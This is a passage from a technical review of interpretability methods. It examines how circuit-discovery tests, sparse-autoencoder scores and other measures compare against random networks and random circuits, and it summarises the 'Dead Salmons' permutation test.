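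- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network's score on an input should be unrelated to the full network's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers have just added at random.

| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
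| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Next argument in a Python docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The results are best for compiled networks, worse for toy networks and worst for GPT-2, as one would expect if the toy solutions are cleaner. But the equivalence test counts only how often the circuit scores higher or lower than the full network, not by how much. A circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

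They also compared the four discovered circuits with random ones. They drew 100 random circuits at each size and built each one from complete paths between input and output. The two GPT-2 circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. These two circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, although they fail all three strict tests. About half the connections in the circuit for years, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

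When the replacement values came from corrupted inputs, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate the circuit.

### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

Networks that have learned nothing are at the other extreme. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping each matrix's mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and in a third, they used the models as they were before training. As a control,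 they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, it read texts in which the feature was active and wrote an explanation, then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where the feature was active. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more for the smallest models. On the usual measures of how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations, the trained and randomised models were also closer to each other than either was to the control.

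A random network can score well because its activations still carry information about which word is in the input. One feature from an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", and another to "papers". Such features are easy to explain correctly, but they are already present in the input.

Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens does distinguish trained models from randomised ones. Entropy is low for a feature that responds to one token and high for one that responds to many. It rose through the layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. The noise control also had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. The trained models differed from the control in having some features with both high entropy and an accurate explanation.

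The share of the loss recovered can't be checked this way, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead describes autoencoders with some parts that are random and stay fixed during training. They did only modestly worse on the loss than ordinary autoencoders, and they matched and sometimes beat them when the random directions could move slightly. On a test that reads concepts from five features at a time, the gap was 3% to 8%. A good loss score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

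### A test against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the time. The proposed test has four steps.

1. Choose a family of networks that lack the mechanism in question, such as the same architecture with random weights.
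2. Run the complete method on the trained network and record its score.
3. Run the same method on B networks drawn from the family and record their scores.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, p is 1/101 (0.0099) if none of them matches the trained network and 5/101 (0.0495) if four do. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches.

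The paper illustrates the test with probes. A probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their randomised copies. In a third experiment, the researchers tested what the later layers of Pythia-160M add by randomising only those layers and keeping the embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in places' map locations. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

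The Gini coefficient would easily pass this test on modular addition, but the test only detects whether training has produced some structure and doesn't measure how clean that structure is. In a random embedding with 128 rows, each frequency's norm combines 256 random values, so the 56 norms differ by only about 4% and the Gini coefficient is about 0.02. Nanda's dropout networks, with Gini coefficients of 0.20 to 0.26, would get the same p-value of 1/101 as the much more concentrated networks trained with weight decay.

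*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls comparison with a random network a low bar. A network trained on shuffled answers may be a better reference for measuring cleanness than one with random weights, because it has learned something even though its training data contain no general rule.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a large comparison of this type for circuits, using a token-copying task. The input is five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. The researchers used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models, using three samples of words from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixed control. Each circuit did better than all 100 random sets with the same number of connections.

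This is a weaker comparison than the one by Shi and colleagues, because the random connections did not have to form paths. The circuits in Pythia-1.4B keep about 2.8% of the connections. A random set of that size has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of including any given chain of three connections, so most random sets would be unlikely to carry the signal to the output.

More surprisingly, the successful circuits differed greatly from each other. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits found with different samples from the same frequency band shared on average only 39% of their combined connections. Circuits from different bands shared 37%. The circuits for rare words were also larger, with 3.2% of the model's connections compared with 2.5% for the most common words. Someone comparing circuit sizes might conclude that the model uses a more complicated method for rare words.

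The functional tests did not support that conclusion. Adding the connections found for only one band to the core shared by all five conditions raised accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the original band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same procedure did detect specialisation in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules, but it could still miss an advantage of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

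The circuit size found by one search is therefore one sample from a range of possible sizes. The researchers suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. They also found that a common shortcut, keeping every outgoing connection of each selected part, hides the problem. In their experiments, it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

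Comparison with random circuits cannot distinguish between two circuits that both work, but a well-chosen intervention sometimes can. For example, if either of two parts of a network is enough to produce the right answer, a circuit with only one of them still matches the network on all normal inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests switching on the missing part when both should be off, which changes the network's answer but not the circuit's. Finding the right intervention in a large model is an open problem.

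### Which measures have had a check

Several results from earlier studies also serve as checks of this kind, although their main purpose was often different.

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier peaks in a language model | Model trained on text with its numbers replaced at random (Fu and colleagues) | The peaks remain |
| Local learning coefficient | Networks that memorise a random operation (Panickssery and Vaintrob) | It grows much faster with the modulus |
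| Circuit-model distance | Random circuits (Mueller and colleagues) | About 0.75, against 0.02 or less for the best methods on easy tasks |
| Circuit size | A nonsense task that the model had no reason to learn (Drori) | A circuit of about 30 nodes still succeeds |

How some other measures treat random networks follows from their definitions. The weight norm can't distinguish a trained network from the randomised models of Heap and colleagues, because random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones have almost the same norm. Compressed size alone would make an untrained network look clean, since it can be compressed to almost nothing. A compact proof can't give a random network too high a score, because the accuracy it guarantees is never higher than the true accuracy.

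Parameter decomposition has passed checks on toy networks with known mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a language model, but their average of 205 subcomponents per token is harder to judge without a reference value. Running the same decomposition on that architecture with random weights would show how much of the apparent simplicity comes from training.
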